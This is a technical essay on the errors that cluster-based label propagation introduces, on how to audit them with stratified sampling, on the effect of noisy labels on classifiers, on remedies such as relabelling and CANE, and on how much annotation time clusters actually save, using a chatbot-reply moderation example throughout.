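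Errors in the opposite direction can matter just as much. The projects in the Kenyan data receive money according to a diversity score, which roughly counts the species present and gives less weight to rare ones. The original labels gave a score of 8.16, but the experts' labels gave 4.94. Lin and colleagues point out that mistaking cattle for a lion adds a rare species to the record, while confusing two common, related species may hardly change the score. An audit should therefore report which classes get mistaken for which.

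### Why rare and serious items disappear

A category appears in the propagated labels only if it is the majority in at least one cluster. Common categories almost always are, but rare ones often have too few members to form a cluster of their own, as happened with some species in the animal photographs.

Serious items are also hard for an embedding to separate from harmless ones, because often only a small detail makes them serious, such as the wrong dose of a medicine. An openly abusive reply is much easier to separate. If the company has already trained its chatbot to avoid obvious failures, the remaining failures will tend to look normal.

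Suppose 30 of the 400 missed replies recommend a dangerous dose. They add only 0.3 percentage points to the error rate. A random audit of 400 replies would include about one of them on average, and 30% of the time it would include none. Any that did turn up would count the same as a slightly rude reply. If one kind of mistake is much worse than the rest, the company needs to look for it separately.

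### Where to sample more heavily

A random sample from the whole data set gives a direct estimate of the overall error rate, because each cluster contributes roughly in proportion to its size. Sampling the same number of items from every cluster is better for finding the clusters with many wrong labels, since a random sample may include only one or two items from a small cluster. The team then has to weight each cluster's error rate by its size to get the overall rate.

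Sampling by label helps when one label is rare. Only about 20 of the 400 audited replies would carry the label "unacceptable". Even if all 20 were labelled correctly, up to 14% of all replies with that label could still be wrong. Auditing 60 of these replies would lower this limit to about 5% if all 60 labels were correct. But this checks only the replies labelled unacceptable. To find unacceptable replies that were missed, annotators must also check some of the 9,500 labelled acceptable.

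Sampling by distance from the centre helps the company decide how far to propagate labels. Suppose that in each mixed cluster all 20 unacceptable replies are among the 25 farthest from the centre. If the company samples the outer quarter of all its clusters separately, it will find about 16% wrong labels there and none closer in. It could then propagate labels only to the inner 75 replies in each cluster and have annotators judge the other 25. If errors are just as common near the centre, the same audit will show that the cut-off is useless.

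Lin and colleagues combine these ideas in a rule for dividing up the judgements. They group items by label and by details such as the camera's location, and then sample each group in proportion to

number of unchecked items × √(e(1 − e))

where e is the group's estimated error rate. Large groups get more judgements, and so do groups whose labels are often wrong. Because the early estimates of e can be poor, the method also spends some of its judgements on purely random items.

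Suppose the company judged five representatives per cluster and they disagreed in 13 clusters. Those clusters hold 1,300 replies, 20% of them with a wrong label, while about 1.6% of the other 8,700 have one. The rule would assign about 130 of the 400 judgements to the 13 clusters and 270 to the rest. Annotators would find roughly 26 errors in the first group and 4 in the second. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the data corrects for over-sampling the 13 clusters and gives 13% × 20% + 87% × 1.6% = 4%. Dividing the 30 errors by the 400 judgements would give 7.5%, which is far too high. The margin of error is about 1.6 points, and a random sample would need almost 600 judgements to match it.

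On the Kenyan data, this rule needed 26% fewer expert reviews than random sampling with the same kind of interval. On a collection of labelled news text, it needed only 4% fewer. The reduction depends on how much the groups differ, and clusters often differ a lot.

Over-sampling small clusters and outliers can recover rare items only if the algorithm has already set them apart. Annotators then give them the right label, and the team may discover a category it hadn't planned for. But if the 30 dangerous replies are in the middle of large clusters, judging every outlier would find none of them. Weighting can't help either. McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026), in *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, note that it corrects a skewed sample only when the probability of selecting each item is known, and no weight can represent a reply that had no chance of selection. The company would do better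 to search for all replies that mention a dose and have annotators judge each one. The tree search on the Shuttle data would also help the company find a first example of a rare category, but not the remaining ones.

An audit also repairs very little by itself. Correcting the 30 errors it found would leave about 370.

Programs that flag suspicious labels are useful for finding errors, but they can miss too many to give a reliable count. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a classifier's predictions to flag probable errors in ImageNet and had people check them. This confirmed errors in 6% of the whole collection. Experts then checked 1,000 unflagged images and found problems with 16% of them, which raised the estimate for the collection to nearly 20%. Many of these images showed several objects and could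 have had more than one label. With propagated labels, a program that uses the same embedding as the clustering will probably overlook many errors, because a mislabelled item resembles its neighbours in that embedding.

### A purity check on radiology reports

In *SemEnrich*, Gulluk and Gevaert (2026) checked propagated labels on sentences from chest X-ray reports. Radiologists often leave out normal findings, so models trained on their reports get too few examples of them. The researchers clustered the sentences and used a language model to label each cluster normal or abnormal from one to three of its sentences. They then added sentences from normal clusters to reports that seemed to lack them.

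On reports from one hospital, this produced 133 normal and 703 abnormal clusters. The researchers checked the normal clusters by having a language model label about 1,000 of their sentences, with at most ten from each large cluster. Mean purity was 97.9%, and in 92.5% of the clusters every sampled sentence was labelled normal. When the researchers weighted each cluster by how often they had used it, purity rose to 99.78%.

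The mean of 97.9% counts small and large clusters equally, so it describes a typical cluster. The weighted figure describes the sentences that reached the training data, of which only 0.22% were abnormal. The weighted figure is higher because the few mixed clusters were rarely used. For a project that propagates labels to every item, the corresponding weight would be cluster size.

A language model did the checking, so the figures measure how consistently such models label the sentences normal. If both the labelling model and the checking model misread a phrase such as "stable chronic changes", the check would count the mistake as agreement. Having radiologists label a few hundred of the same sentences, without seeing the model's labels, would show how often this happens. Gulluk and Gevaert acknowledge that no expert verified the added sentences.

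Ten sentences are also too few to check a single cluster reliably, which matters most for clusters that appear in many reports. The cluster for normal heart size alone appears in 22% of them.

The check covered only what the method needed. It left out the 703 abnormal clusters, which a classifier of normal and abnormal sentences would also have to learn from. It also left out the sentences that belonged to no cluster, which made up 64% of all sentences in the researchers' main collection. Purity also doesn't show that an added sentence is true of the patient, since "The heart is normal in size" is a normal finding even in the report of someone whose heart is enlarged.

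### Why test data need their own labels

Developers measure a classifier's accuracy on test data kept out of training. Setting aside a tenth of the propagated data gives a poor test set. Its labels contain the same mistakes as the training data, so a classifier scores well by repeating them.

Compare two classifiers on the company's replies. One has learned to reproduce the clusters' labels exactly, and the other gets every reply right.

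| Classifier | Accuracy on propagated labels | True accuracy | True recall for unacceptable replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the clusters' labels | 100% | 96% | 56% |
| Labels every reply correctly | 96% | 100% | 100% |

The contaminated test ranks the classifiers in the wrong order. Even the perfect classifier appears to raise 400 false alarms, because propagation labelled 400 unacceptable replies as acceptable. A larger test set doesn't help, because the same share of its labels is wrong.

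Northcutt and colleagues observed such a reversal in ImageNet, whose errors had other causes. They compared 34 image classifiers on the test images whose wrong labels people had corrected. NASNet, a large model, ranked first against the wrong labels and 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first. Some of this may be due to how the researchers flagged possible errors. They relied on ResNet-50, a model closely related to ResNet-18, and so favoured images where ResNet-50 disagreed with the given label. The ranking hardly changed on the full test set, because the corrected images made up only about 3% of it. The researchers calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if that share rose to 9%.

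Test labels can be contaminated even when people have reviewed each one. Schroeder and colleagues scored the same GPT-4 themes against the majority choices of two groups of annotators. The average F1 was 0.47 for annotators who had worked unaided and 0.79 for those who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

The company therefore needs test replies drawn at random and judged individually by annotators who haven't seen any earlier label. Its 400 audited replies meet these conditions and can be used if the company removes them from the training data. The cluster representatives are unsuitable because central members are easier than average and the training labels depend on the representatives. The individually judged members of mixed clusters are also unsuitable on their own, because they are harder than average.

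These judgements belong in the labelling budget. McEwen and colleagues reviewed 164 studies of machine learning for wildlife monitoring, mostly about active learning, and found that hardly any had counted the cost of test labels. Counting them raises the company's total from 100 judgements to 500, which is still only 5% of full manual labelling. Northcutt and colleagues recommend prioritising test labels when money is short, even if that means worse training labels.

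## Training a classifier on propagated labels

Of the company's 10,000 replies, 400 have wrong labels. The harm these do to a classifier trained on the replies depends less on their number than on where they fall. The classifier can average out most random noise, but it may learn the structured noise from mixed clusters as part of the task.

### What random errors cost

Suppose every label has the same chance ρ of being wrong, whatever the reply's content or true label. Take a group of replies that the classifier can't tell apart. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) gives the share of them that will carry a particular label:

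share with the label = (1 − 2ρ) × true share + ρ

If 70% of the group is truly unacceptable and ρ is 20%, then 0.6 × 70% + 20% = 62% are labelled "unacceptable". The majority is smaller, but "unacceptable" is still the best prediction. As long as ρ is below 50%, the errors move every share towards 50% but never past it, so the best possible classifier stays the same.

With more than two categories, the limit is higher if random errors are spread evenly over the wrong categories. For K categories, *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) proves that the best classifier remains the best up to an error rate of (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten categories. If all the errors in a category go to the same wrong category, the limit drops back to 50%.

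Random errors make the majority harder to detect in a small sample because they reduce its lead to 1 − 2ρ times its original size. Chance variation in a sample of n labels is proportional to 1/√n, so making up for the smaller lead takes about 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many labels.

| Random error rate | (1 − 2ρ)² | Clean labels that 10,000 noisy ones are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.85 | 8,500 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 6,400 |
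| 20% | 0.36 | 3,600 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 400 |

*On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (2016) derives the same factor for a leaf of a decision tree, which is a group of items that the tree treats alike. If the majority class leads by a share m, more than 2 ln(1/δ) / (m²(1 − 2ρ)²) labels will keep it the majority with probability at least 1 − δ. For a leaf split 80 to 20 and a δ of 5%, this requires about 46 labels at 20% noise and 416 at 40%.

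Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, analysed the k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an item the most common label among its k closest training items. Random label errors at rate ρ multiply the part of the classifier's error that comes from chance variation by 1/(1 − 2ρ)² and leave the rest unchanged. With k adjusted to suit the noise, n noisy labels give about the same error above the lowest possible level as n(1 − 2ρ)² clean labels.

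The approximation assumes two categories, a large training set and a mix of labels that changes smoothly from one region of the data to the next. It also assumes that errors are independent of each other, of the reply's content and of its true label. *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (2026) proves a minimum number of labels for telling two candidate classifiers apart. Under heavy noise this minimum also grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ρ)², so no method can entirely avoid the effect of label noise.

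Some classifiers don't recover from label errors even with unlimited data. Cannings and colleagues simulated two categories containing 90% and 10% of the items, and flipped 30% of the labels. As the training set grew, the error rate of the nearest-neighbour classifier came close to 7%, the lowest possible. The error rate of linear discriminant analysis stayed clearly above that. This method relies on estimates of each category's size and average, and random flips make a rare category look larger than it is. With 4% random errors, for example, the company would have 1,228 replies labelled unacceptable instead of 900.

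### Errors that more data cannot remove

Cannings and colleagues require the error rates of the two categories to add up to less than 100% at each point in the data if the best classifier is to stay the same. A mixed cluster labelled "acceptable" doesn't meet this condition, because the rates are 0% for acceptable replies and 100% for unacceptable ones, which add up to exactly 100%. The label gives information about the cluster but doesn't identify which of its members are unacceptable.

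Collecting more replies doesn't change this. If the company gathered 100,000 replies with the same make-up, its 20 mixed clusters would contain 4,000 wrong labels instead of 400, all on unacceptable replies. A classifier able to recognise these replies would learn from ten times as many examples that they are acceptable. In *Weakly Supervised Active Learning with Cluster Annotation*, accuracy stagnated when experts labelled only clusters.

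The harm from propagated labels depends on what the classifier could have learned from correct ones. If it can't distinguish the 20 unacceptable replies in a cluster from the 80 acceptable ones, "acceptable" is its best prediction for all 100 even with correct labels. But it would have learned from correct labels that such replies are unacceptable 20% of the time, and the company could send every reply with an estimated risk above 10% to a human reviewer. With propagated labels, the estimated risk is close to zero, so no reviewer sees these replies.

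If the classifier can distinguish them, propagation costs it correct predictions. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, measure how much information the noisy labels carry about the true ones at each point. For two categories, their measure of relative signal strength is

(noisy share − ½) / (true share − ½), or 0 if this is negative

The strength is 0.12/0.20 = 0.6 where 70% of replies are truly unacceptable and 62% carry that label. It is zero where all the replies are truly unacceptable but all carry the label "acceptable". If the strength is too low for a share ε of the data, in the worst case no learning method can get its extra error below ε/2, however many noisy labels it has. Even if the affected region were identified, a method could do no better there than guess, which would be right half the time. For the company, ε is 4% if the classifier's features separate all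 400 mislabelled replies from the rest, so the worst case is at least two percentage points of extra error.

This describes the worst case without further assumptions, so a particular classifier may do better on particular data. But it explains why an overall error rate far below 50% is no guarantee. The error rate can be 4% across the whole dataset and 100% for one kind of reply.

Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, tested this on artificial data with up to ten categories. With ten categories and uniformly random errors, their neural network stayed accurate until the error rate approached 90%. When they mislabelled items that clearly belonged to one category, giving each the next most likely label, accuracy fell significantly at error rates of only 10% and 20%. Such errors create a false boundary in the middle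 of a category. The difference between kinds of error seemed to shrink with more categories.

Errors near the true boundary can be much less harmful. In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) trained logistic regression on three datasets, about banknotes, breast tumours and telescope signals, using an algorithm to select up to 100 uncertain items from each for labelling. Uy compared errors concentrated on difficult items with the same proportion of random errors. In 24 comparisons, the concentrated errors never did significantly more harm, and in two they did less, by 1.4 and 1.9 percentage points of accuracy averaged over the two classes. This is compatible with the theory, because Uy kept the chance of an error below 45% for every item. Each item was therefore more likely to receive a correct label than a wrong one, unlike the minority items in a mixed cluster.

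### An experiment with injected errors

In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) measured how both kinds of error affect the accuracy of a modern text classifier. Their model, Laya, reads a message and a question with fixed options, such as which department should handle a support ticket, and picks an option. They trained it on 2,818 examples and tested it on 1,065 others whose labels they left unchanged. A language model wrote all the examples.

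They then replaced some training labels with wrong ones. They chose some of the wrong labels at random from the other options. For the rest, they always used the option that models trained on the original labels most often confused with the right answer. For comparison, they trained a simpler classifier on the same labels, using counts of words and letter sequences.

| Wrong training labels | Accuracy lost by Laya | Accuracy lost by the simpler classifier |
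|---|---|---|
| 10%, random | 0.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 20%, random | 3.4 points | 6.9 points |
| 40%, random | 8.7 points | 19.5 points |
| 20%, to an easily confused option | 7.4 points | 10.1 points |

Laya reached 86.9% accuracy without added label errors. Changing labels to an easily confused option lowered its accuracy more than twice as much as the same number of random errors. Each of Laya's results with added errors comes from a single training run, and the loss in accuracy at 10% errors could be anything up to 1.7 points. The researchers also chose the easily confused options from mistakes on the test examples, which may exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of error.

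Khan and Misri also compared having noisy labels with having fewer labels. With 20% random errors, the full 2,818 examples were worth about 1,098 clean ones, or 39% as many. With 20% of labels changed to an easily confused option, they were worth only about 455, or 16%. When half as many examples were used, with 20% random errors, they were worth 34% as many clean ones.

The approximation gives 36% for 20% random errors, which is close to 39%. The agreement is probably partly luck, since many of the questions have more than two options and the researchers read the figures off a fitted curve. At 40% noise the approximation gives about 110 clean examples, which is far too few, because Laya's accuracy of 78.1% corresponds to around 400 on its learning curve. Random errors spread over several options do less damage than the two-category formula assumes. Laya also reached 69.4% before any of this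 training, so it didn't depend on the new labels alone.

Wrong labels also affected the model's stated confidence. Its average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy without added errors, and 12.3 points below with 20% random errors. A company that sends uncertain replies to human reviewers would have to choose a new confidence threshold using correctly labelled data.

The researchers injected these errors rather than producing them by labelling clusters. Even with easily confused options, they picked the affected examples at random, so about 80% of the examples of each kind kept the right label. In a mixed cluster, all the minority items get the wrong label. The 7.4-point loss therefore can't be used to estimate the loss from 20% propagation errors, which could well be larger.

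### How a classifier can outperform its labels

The argument that a classifier learns the clusters' errors depends on the classifier using features similar to those used for clustering. A classifier with richer features may group the replies differently. Suppose the replies are clustered by topic, and the unacceptable ones are rude. In an embedding that captures tone, a rude reply about tax may be closer to rude replies about cooking than to polite ones about tax.

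Of the 900 unacceptable replies, 500 carry the right label and 400 the wrong one. If all 900 are close together in the new embedding, a classifier that gives similar replies the same answer will follow the majority and label them all unacceptable. Its answers are then correct for all 900, including the 400 whose training labels are wrong.

But the 400 mislabelled replies may be of a different kind. If they are polite answers with a wrong dose and the other 500 are abusive, the wrong-dose replies mostly resemble one another. They are all labelled "acceptable", so smoothing over similar replies leaves every error in place.

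Two theoretical papers describe when the correction works. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) shows that a classifier is accurate on the true labels if it fits the imperfect ones well enough and classifies neighbouring items consistently. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) extends this to a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels. Both results require expansion, roughly meaning that any sizeable group of mislabelled items has enough correctly labelled neighbours of the same true class. The rude replies meet this condition, unlike the dose replies.

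*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) traces the correction to items that combine a familiar pattern with one that only the stronger model can use. For example, a reply might contain open abuse and a wrong dose. It gets the correct label from its cluster because of the abuse, but a good classifier could also learn something about the dose from it. The company would need enough such replies for this to help.

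Two experiments give some evidence that richer features make a classifier more resistant to wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on features that another model had learned without labels. They did nothing to handle the label noise, yet got the best results at the time on CIFAR-N, a collection of small photographs whose labels contain real annotators' mistakes. In Khan and Misri's experiment, Laya lost less accuracy than the simpler classifier from the same wrong labels. Neither experiment used propagated labels, so they don't show that good features undo the errors of mixed clusters.

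Propagation can even remove noise. Cannings and colleagues prove that imperfect labels can improve a classifier if, near the decision boundary, they match the most likely label more often than the original labels do. Suppose 20% of the replies in a cluster are labelled "unacceptable" only because annotators disagree about borderline cases. Giving every reply in the cluster the majority label removes inconsistencies that the classifier couldn't have predicted. The company can check this by having two annotators judge the minority replies separately. If both usually call them unacceptable, propagation has erased a real difference.

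### Remedies for wrong labels

The simplest remedy is to leave impure clusters out of training, for example by propagating a label only if all of a cluster's representatives share it. This removes most of the wrong labels, but also many of the difficult replies.

A less drastic option is to weight each reply by 2p − 1, where p is its cluster's estimated purity. The company could then count a reply from a pure cluster fully, one from an 80%-pure cluster as 0.6, and one from an evenly split cluster not at all. In the example with rude replies, the 400 wrong labels would count as 240 against 500 right ones, raising the correct label's share of the vote from 56% to 68%. Weighting makes no difference for the dose replies, because there are still no correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones.

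Noise-robust losses reduce the influence of training labels to which the classifier gives a low probability. The usual training loss is −ln(p), where p is now the probability that the classifier gives to the training label. This loss is 0.7 if p is 50% and 4.6 if p is 1%, so the labels the classifier rates least likely have the most influence on training. A loss of 1 − p never exceeds 1. Symmetric cross-entropy, a standard robust loss, adds a bounded term of this kind to the usual loss. This helps with isolated errors, but not after the classifier has learned an error shared by a whole cluster, because it then gives the wrong labels a high probability.

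Confident learning looks for wrong labels and removes them. The program divides the data into several parts and predicts the labels in each part with a classifier trained on the others. If the classifier confidently predicts a different label, the program flags the original as suspect. It also uses these disagreements to estimate how often each category is mistaken for each of the others. With propagated labels, the company should keep each cluster together when it divides the data. Otherwise the classifier will train on a mislabelled reply's neighbours, which have the same wrong label, and repeat the error.

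Oyen and colleagues compared such methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten categories. Each wrong label depended on the photograph's appearance and was the visually nearest category. The table also includes MixUp, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, and Co-Teaching, in which two networks select examples for each other.

| Method | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong |
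|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | 88.6% | 82.5% | 32.1% |
| MixUp | 88.7% | 76.1% | 41.8% |
| Co-Teaching | 87.2% | 64.0% | 28.8% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 87.3% | 74.7% | 24.0% |

All four methods did similarly well with 20% wrong labels, and all failed at 60%. No method was best throughout. At 20%, their accuracy was within two points of what they achieved when the errors depended only on the category, so errors that depend on appearance aren't always much worse. The comparison has no untreated classifier, so it doesn't show how much each remedy helped. On the artificial data, confident learning and Co-Teaching improved accuracy at 10% noise. At higher rates, confident learning had little effect and Co-Teaching did worse than no remedy.

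None of these methods can supply the right label for a kind of reply that is always mislabelled, so new judgements are needed. Forhad and Shi (2026), in *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, spent about a fifth of an annotation budget on rechecking existing labels. Their algorithm looked for items close to the classifier's boundary and, increasingly as training went on, items whose labels conflicted with those of similar items.

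With 30% random label errors on images of handwritten digits, this method reached 95% accuracy late in training, compared with 88% from rechecking the same number of random items. With systematic confusions, such as labelling a 7 as a 1, accuracy was 85% with this method, 74% with random rechecks and 70% when the whole budget went on new items. ActiveLab, an existing method for choosing items to recheck, reached 84%, so most of the benefit came from rechecking suspicious labels rather than from this particular algorithm.

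Rechecking should work even better on propagated labels than it did in Forhad and Shi's tests. There, the same error-prone annotator judged an item again and could repeat the mistake, whereas the company's annotators would be seeing most of the replies for the first time. However, like other programs that flag suspicious labels, the search needs a different embedding from the one used for clustering. When annotators find an error, it is also worth checking the most similar replies in the cluster, because correcting one of 20 similar errors leaves the other 19 in the training data.

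### Estimating errors separately for each cluster

Most methods for noisy labels assume that the error rate is the same throughout a category. Thapaliya, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Where LLM Annotators Fail*, found large differences within categories. They used GPT-3.5 to label documents connected by links, such as papers that cite each other. In DBLP, a collection of computer science publications, GPT-3.5 labelled 64.7% of one category correctly, but its accuracy ranged from 81.0% in that category's easiest cluster to 21.6% in its hardest.

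Their method, CANE, estimates a separate error pattern for each combination of cluster and category. It does not copy one label to a whole cluster. Instead it uses the clusters to decide which labels to trust:

1. An algorithm embeds the documents and forms twice as many clusters as there are categories.
2. The language model labels central documents from each cluster, 50 per category in total.
3. CANE uses the first 40% of these labels to estimate reliability. For each document, it measures how many of its labelled neighbours have the same label, counting both linked documents and documents with similar embeddings. The average for a cluster and category is the reliability of that label there.
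4. A classifier that also uses the links learns from the labels and predicts the rest. CANE adds its confident predictions to the training data, but demands more confidence where labels are unreliable.
5. CANE corrects a label if the classifier disagrees with it and enough labelled neighbours support the classifier. It then trains the final classifier.

The reliability T, between 0 and 1, affects both decisions. In step 4, the required confidence rises by about 0.3 × (1 − T), so with a basic threshold of 0.5, a prediction needs a confidence of about 0.53 where T is 0.9 and 0.71 where T is 0.3. In step 5, the share of neighbours that must support a correction is 0.5 + 0.5 × T, which is 95% where T is 0.9 and 65% where T is 0.3. CANE estimates only how often a label is right, and assumes that errors spread evenly over the other categories.

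The clusters in the five datasets had an average purity of 63 to 80%, so giving each cluster its majority label would have mislabelled very roughly 20 to 37% of the documents. Thapaliya and colleagues wanted to avoid blaming the annotator for this mixture. Documents in a mixed cluster get different labels even if every label is correct, so disagreement within the cluster is a poor measure of annotation errors.

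CANE treated two mixed clusters differently because their labels differed in reliability. Cluster 16 in WikiCS, a collection of Wikipedia articles, had 388 members and a purity of 43%. CANE gave the label of its largest category a reliability of only 0.31, so it added few predictions there and corrected labels more readily. Cluster 4 in DBLP had a purity of 52%, but one category's label had a reliability of 0.74, so CANE kept more of those labels. A rule based on purity alone might have discarded them.

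Thapaliya and colleagues tested CANE with two types of classifier on each dataset. CANE beat the best earlier method, LoCLE, in eight of the ten combinations of classifier and dataset, with an average accuracy of 76.6% compared with LoCLE's 75.4%. Its largest gain was 6.1 points, on WikiCS, and its largest loss was 4.8 points, on Cora, a small citation network. With a quarter of the labels, CANE's average advantage when using one of the classifiers was almost five points.

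Only a small part of this came from modelling the errors. When the researchers removed the reliability estimates but kept the rest of the method, accuracy fell by about half a point on average. Nearly all of that half point came from estimating reliability separately for each cluster. In step 4, a simpler measure of how much the classifier's confidence varied within a cluster worked about as well. The results support treating clusters differently, but they don't show that a project needs such a detailed error model.

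CANE's corrections were useful but often wrong. Of its 4,787 changes, 56.8% produced the right label, 23.0% replaced a right label with a wrong one, and the rest replaced one wrong label with another. CANE also needs enough labels for each combination of cluster and category. On a collection of scientific papers with 40 categories, 97% of the combinations had too few labels, and the researchers advise against using CANE there.

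CANE can also overestimate reliability when errors are consistent. In one Cora cluster, 96% of the documents belonged to a single category, and the language model labelled none of them correctly. Because almost all the neighbours had the same wrong label, the estimated reliability was too high. Propagated labels always agree within their cluster, so the company can't use agreement to judge them. It would have to estimate each cluster's reliability from human judgements of randomly chosen members.

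## Time and accuracy compared with other ways to spend the budget

Labelling by cluster takes far fewer judgements than labelling every item by hand, but this comparison overstates the savings for two reasons. It usually counts judging a whole cluster as no more work than judging one item. It also leaves out alternatives that are often much cheaper than full manual labelling, such as labelling a small sample or having a language model label every item.

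### Matching full manual labelling

In 2018, Perez, Lebret and Aberer compared cluster labels with full manual labelling in *Weakly Supervised Active Learning with Cluster Annotation*. They used the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10 and 21,600 satellite images from EuroSAT, each with ten categories. Their classifier was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet.

Their most successful version combined judgements of individual images with judgements of clusters. In each round on CIFAR-10, annotators labelled the 500 images the network was least certain about. An algorithm then clustered the remaining images, with 50 to 100 per cluster on average, and annotators judged 500 clusters. After each round the researchers kept the individual labels but discarded the propagated ones and clustered those images again, so a wrong propagated label didn't have to stay in the training data.

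This version roughly matched the accuracy of training on fully labelled data, which was 95.0% on CIFAR-10 and 97.3% on EuroSAT. It needed 9,000 judgements instead of 50,000 on CIFAR-10, and 2,800 instead of 21,600 on EuroSAT. When annotators judged only clusters, accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. Adding the uncertain images solved this, because the network got correct labels for difficult cases and the clusters were purer with those images removed before clustering. Judging the clusters first and the uncertain images afterwards worked slightly less well and produced more wrong labels.

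No real annotators took part. A program used the exact share of each category in a cluster and labelled the cluster whenever at least 80% of its images belonged to one category. A person looking at 70 small photographs could easily mistake a cluster that is 75% pure for one that is 85% pure. Perez and colleagues also counted each cluster as one judgement, arguing that people can skim images quickly.

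The result depends heavily on that last assumption. Half of the 9,000 judgements on CIFAR-10 were of clusters. If judging a cluster takes ten times as long as judging an image, the total work equals 4,500 + 10 × 4,500 = 49,500 image judgements, and almost none of the saving is left. On EuroSAT, the saving disappears when judging a cluster takes about 14 times as long.

### How long people take to judge clusters

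Grading short answers is a similar task, because many students give the same answer in slightly different words. In *Powergrading*, Basu, Jacobs and Vanderwende (2013) collected 698 answers to each of ten questions from the US citizenship test. A program sorted the answers to each question into ten clusters with five subclusters each. A simulated teacher could mark a whole cluster right or wrong, then correct a subcluster or a single answer. After the three most useful actions, finishing a question took another 37 on average, so grading it took about 40 actions instead of 698. When the program could use an answer key to mark some clusters itself, 30 actions remained instead of 37.

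Part of this saving comes from identical answers. The average question had 253 different answers, ignoring capital letters, so a teacher who graded each different answer once would avoid almost two thirds of the work. Clusters helped least on questions with the most varied answers. "What did the Declaration of Independence do?" drew 586 different answers, and between 87 and 154 actions remained, depending on whose grades the simulated teacher was trying to reproduce. The three human graders also disagreed about this question, with one accepting 492 answers and the other two accepting 587.

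The simulated teacher knew the right grade for every answer, so the count leaves out the reading that a real teacher would do to find the exceptions. For example, if the program marked every answer correct and the teacher then regraded the incorrect ones, the same count would average just over 100 actions. But a real teacher would have to read all 698 answers to find the incorrect ones.

Real teachers were faster with clusters, but probably by much less than the action counts suggest. In *Divide and correct* (2014), Brooks, Basu and colleagues had 25 teachers grade answers both in clusters and in an ordinary list. They graded substantially faster and gave students more feedback when they used clusters. Of the 25 teachers, 21 preferred the clusters overall and 19 considered them more effective.

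The only detailed speeds come from one participant's log, shown in a Microsoft Research (2014) presentation of the study. This teacher graded 120 answers in 20 minutes with the list, or 6 a minute, and 196 answers in 9 minutes with clusters, or about 21 a minute. That is 3.5 times as fast, whereas Basu and colleagues' simulation reduced the number of actions about 17-fold. The teacher progressed in bursts when grading a cluster, then more slowly while refining and searching. One person's speed on one question can't establish a typical figure. The evidence on quality is limited to opinions, such as a teacher's comment that clusters made grading more consistent and misreadings less likely.

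In *Collaborative Learning of Semi-Supervised Clustering and Classification for Labeling Uncurated Data*, Mousavi, Lee and colleagues (2020) timed one person sorting photographs into categories such as hand, foot and head. The photographs came from research on human decomposition. The times for clustered photographs include picking out those in the wrong cluster.

| Photographs | Without clusters | With clusters | Speed-up |
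|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 13 min 22 s | 4 min 41 s | 2.9 times |
| 300 | 43 min 52 s | 11 min 34 s | 3.8 times |

The speed-up was larger for 300 photographs partly because clusters were compared with a method that slows down as the set grows. Without clusters, the person scrolled through all the photographs on one page looking for those in the same category, which took 5.3 seconds per photograph for the small set and 8.8 seconds for the large one. At 5.3 seconds each, the 300 photographs would have taken about 27 minutes, and using clusters would have been only 2.3 times as fast. The same person also labelled the same photographs both ways, so practice could have made whichever method came second faster.

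Grouping can also slow people down. Falconieri (2019), in *VisJSClassificator*, had three people label 85 screenshots of phishing websites with both a standard tool, which showed one screenshot at a time, and a new tool, which showed them all as a graph and let people drag similar ones together. All three were slower with the graph, taking 8 minutes instead of 6, 42 instead of 19, and 56 instead of 35. One of them also labelled the full set of 475 screenshots, in 64 minutes with the graph and 49 with the standard tool.

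These people formed the groups by hand, which a clustering algorithm would normally do, so the results are weak evidence against cluster labelling. On the full set, the large groups were complete within ten minutes, and most of the lost time went on groups of one or two pictures. A project with many outliers or tiny clusters would have the same problem even with a good algorithm.

The graph made the labels more consistent. With the standard tool, users often gave similar pictures different subsets of three labels that could have applied to all of them. They were also reluctant to create a new label for a rare kind of picture, partly because they would have had to recheck earlier pictures, so they chose "other".

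In a larger experiment, reported in *cVIL*, Matt, Zeppelzauer and Waldner (2024) asked 16 people to label sets of 2,000 portraits by hair colour or by whether the person wore glasses. One interface showed the portraits as points on a t-SNE map. The other, cVIL, arranged them by predicted category and by the classifier's uncertainty. Median accuracy was 98.4% with cVIL and 96.05% with the map. Median time was 16 minutes with cVIL and 18.5 minutes with the map, but the difference in time could be due to chance.

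Both interfaces allowed people to label many portraits at once, so the experiment doesn't compare group labels with individual ones. But it suggests that accuracy depended mostly on the individual labels. About 100 individual labels with cVIL led to the same accuracy as about 600 with the map, while the number of portraits labelled in batches made no noticeable difference.

The accuracy figures also exclude one participant, who ruined the result by choosing the wrong category for a single batch in cVIL. A wrong click can spoil hundreds of labels when annotating clusters, but only one in full manual labelling. An interface for labelling clusters should therefore ask for confirmation when the chosen label differs from the predicted one, as Matt and colleagues recommend.

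When an algorithm had formed the clusters, the measured speed-ups were by a factor of about three or four, and each measurement came from one person. Savings in labelling actions, such as the 98.3% in *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images*, are not equivalent to savings in time.

### A break-even formula

Whether clusters save time depends on how long a cluster takes relative to an item. Let t be the time per item and c the time per cluster. The project has N items in K clusters. Annotators judge u items individually because these are outliers or belong to mixed clusters, and another a items for the audit. Cluster labelling is faster than full manual labelling if

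K × c + (u + a) × t < N × t

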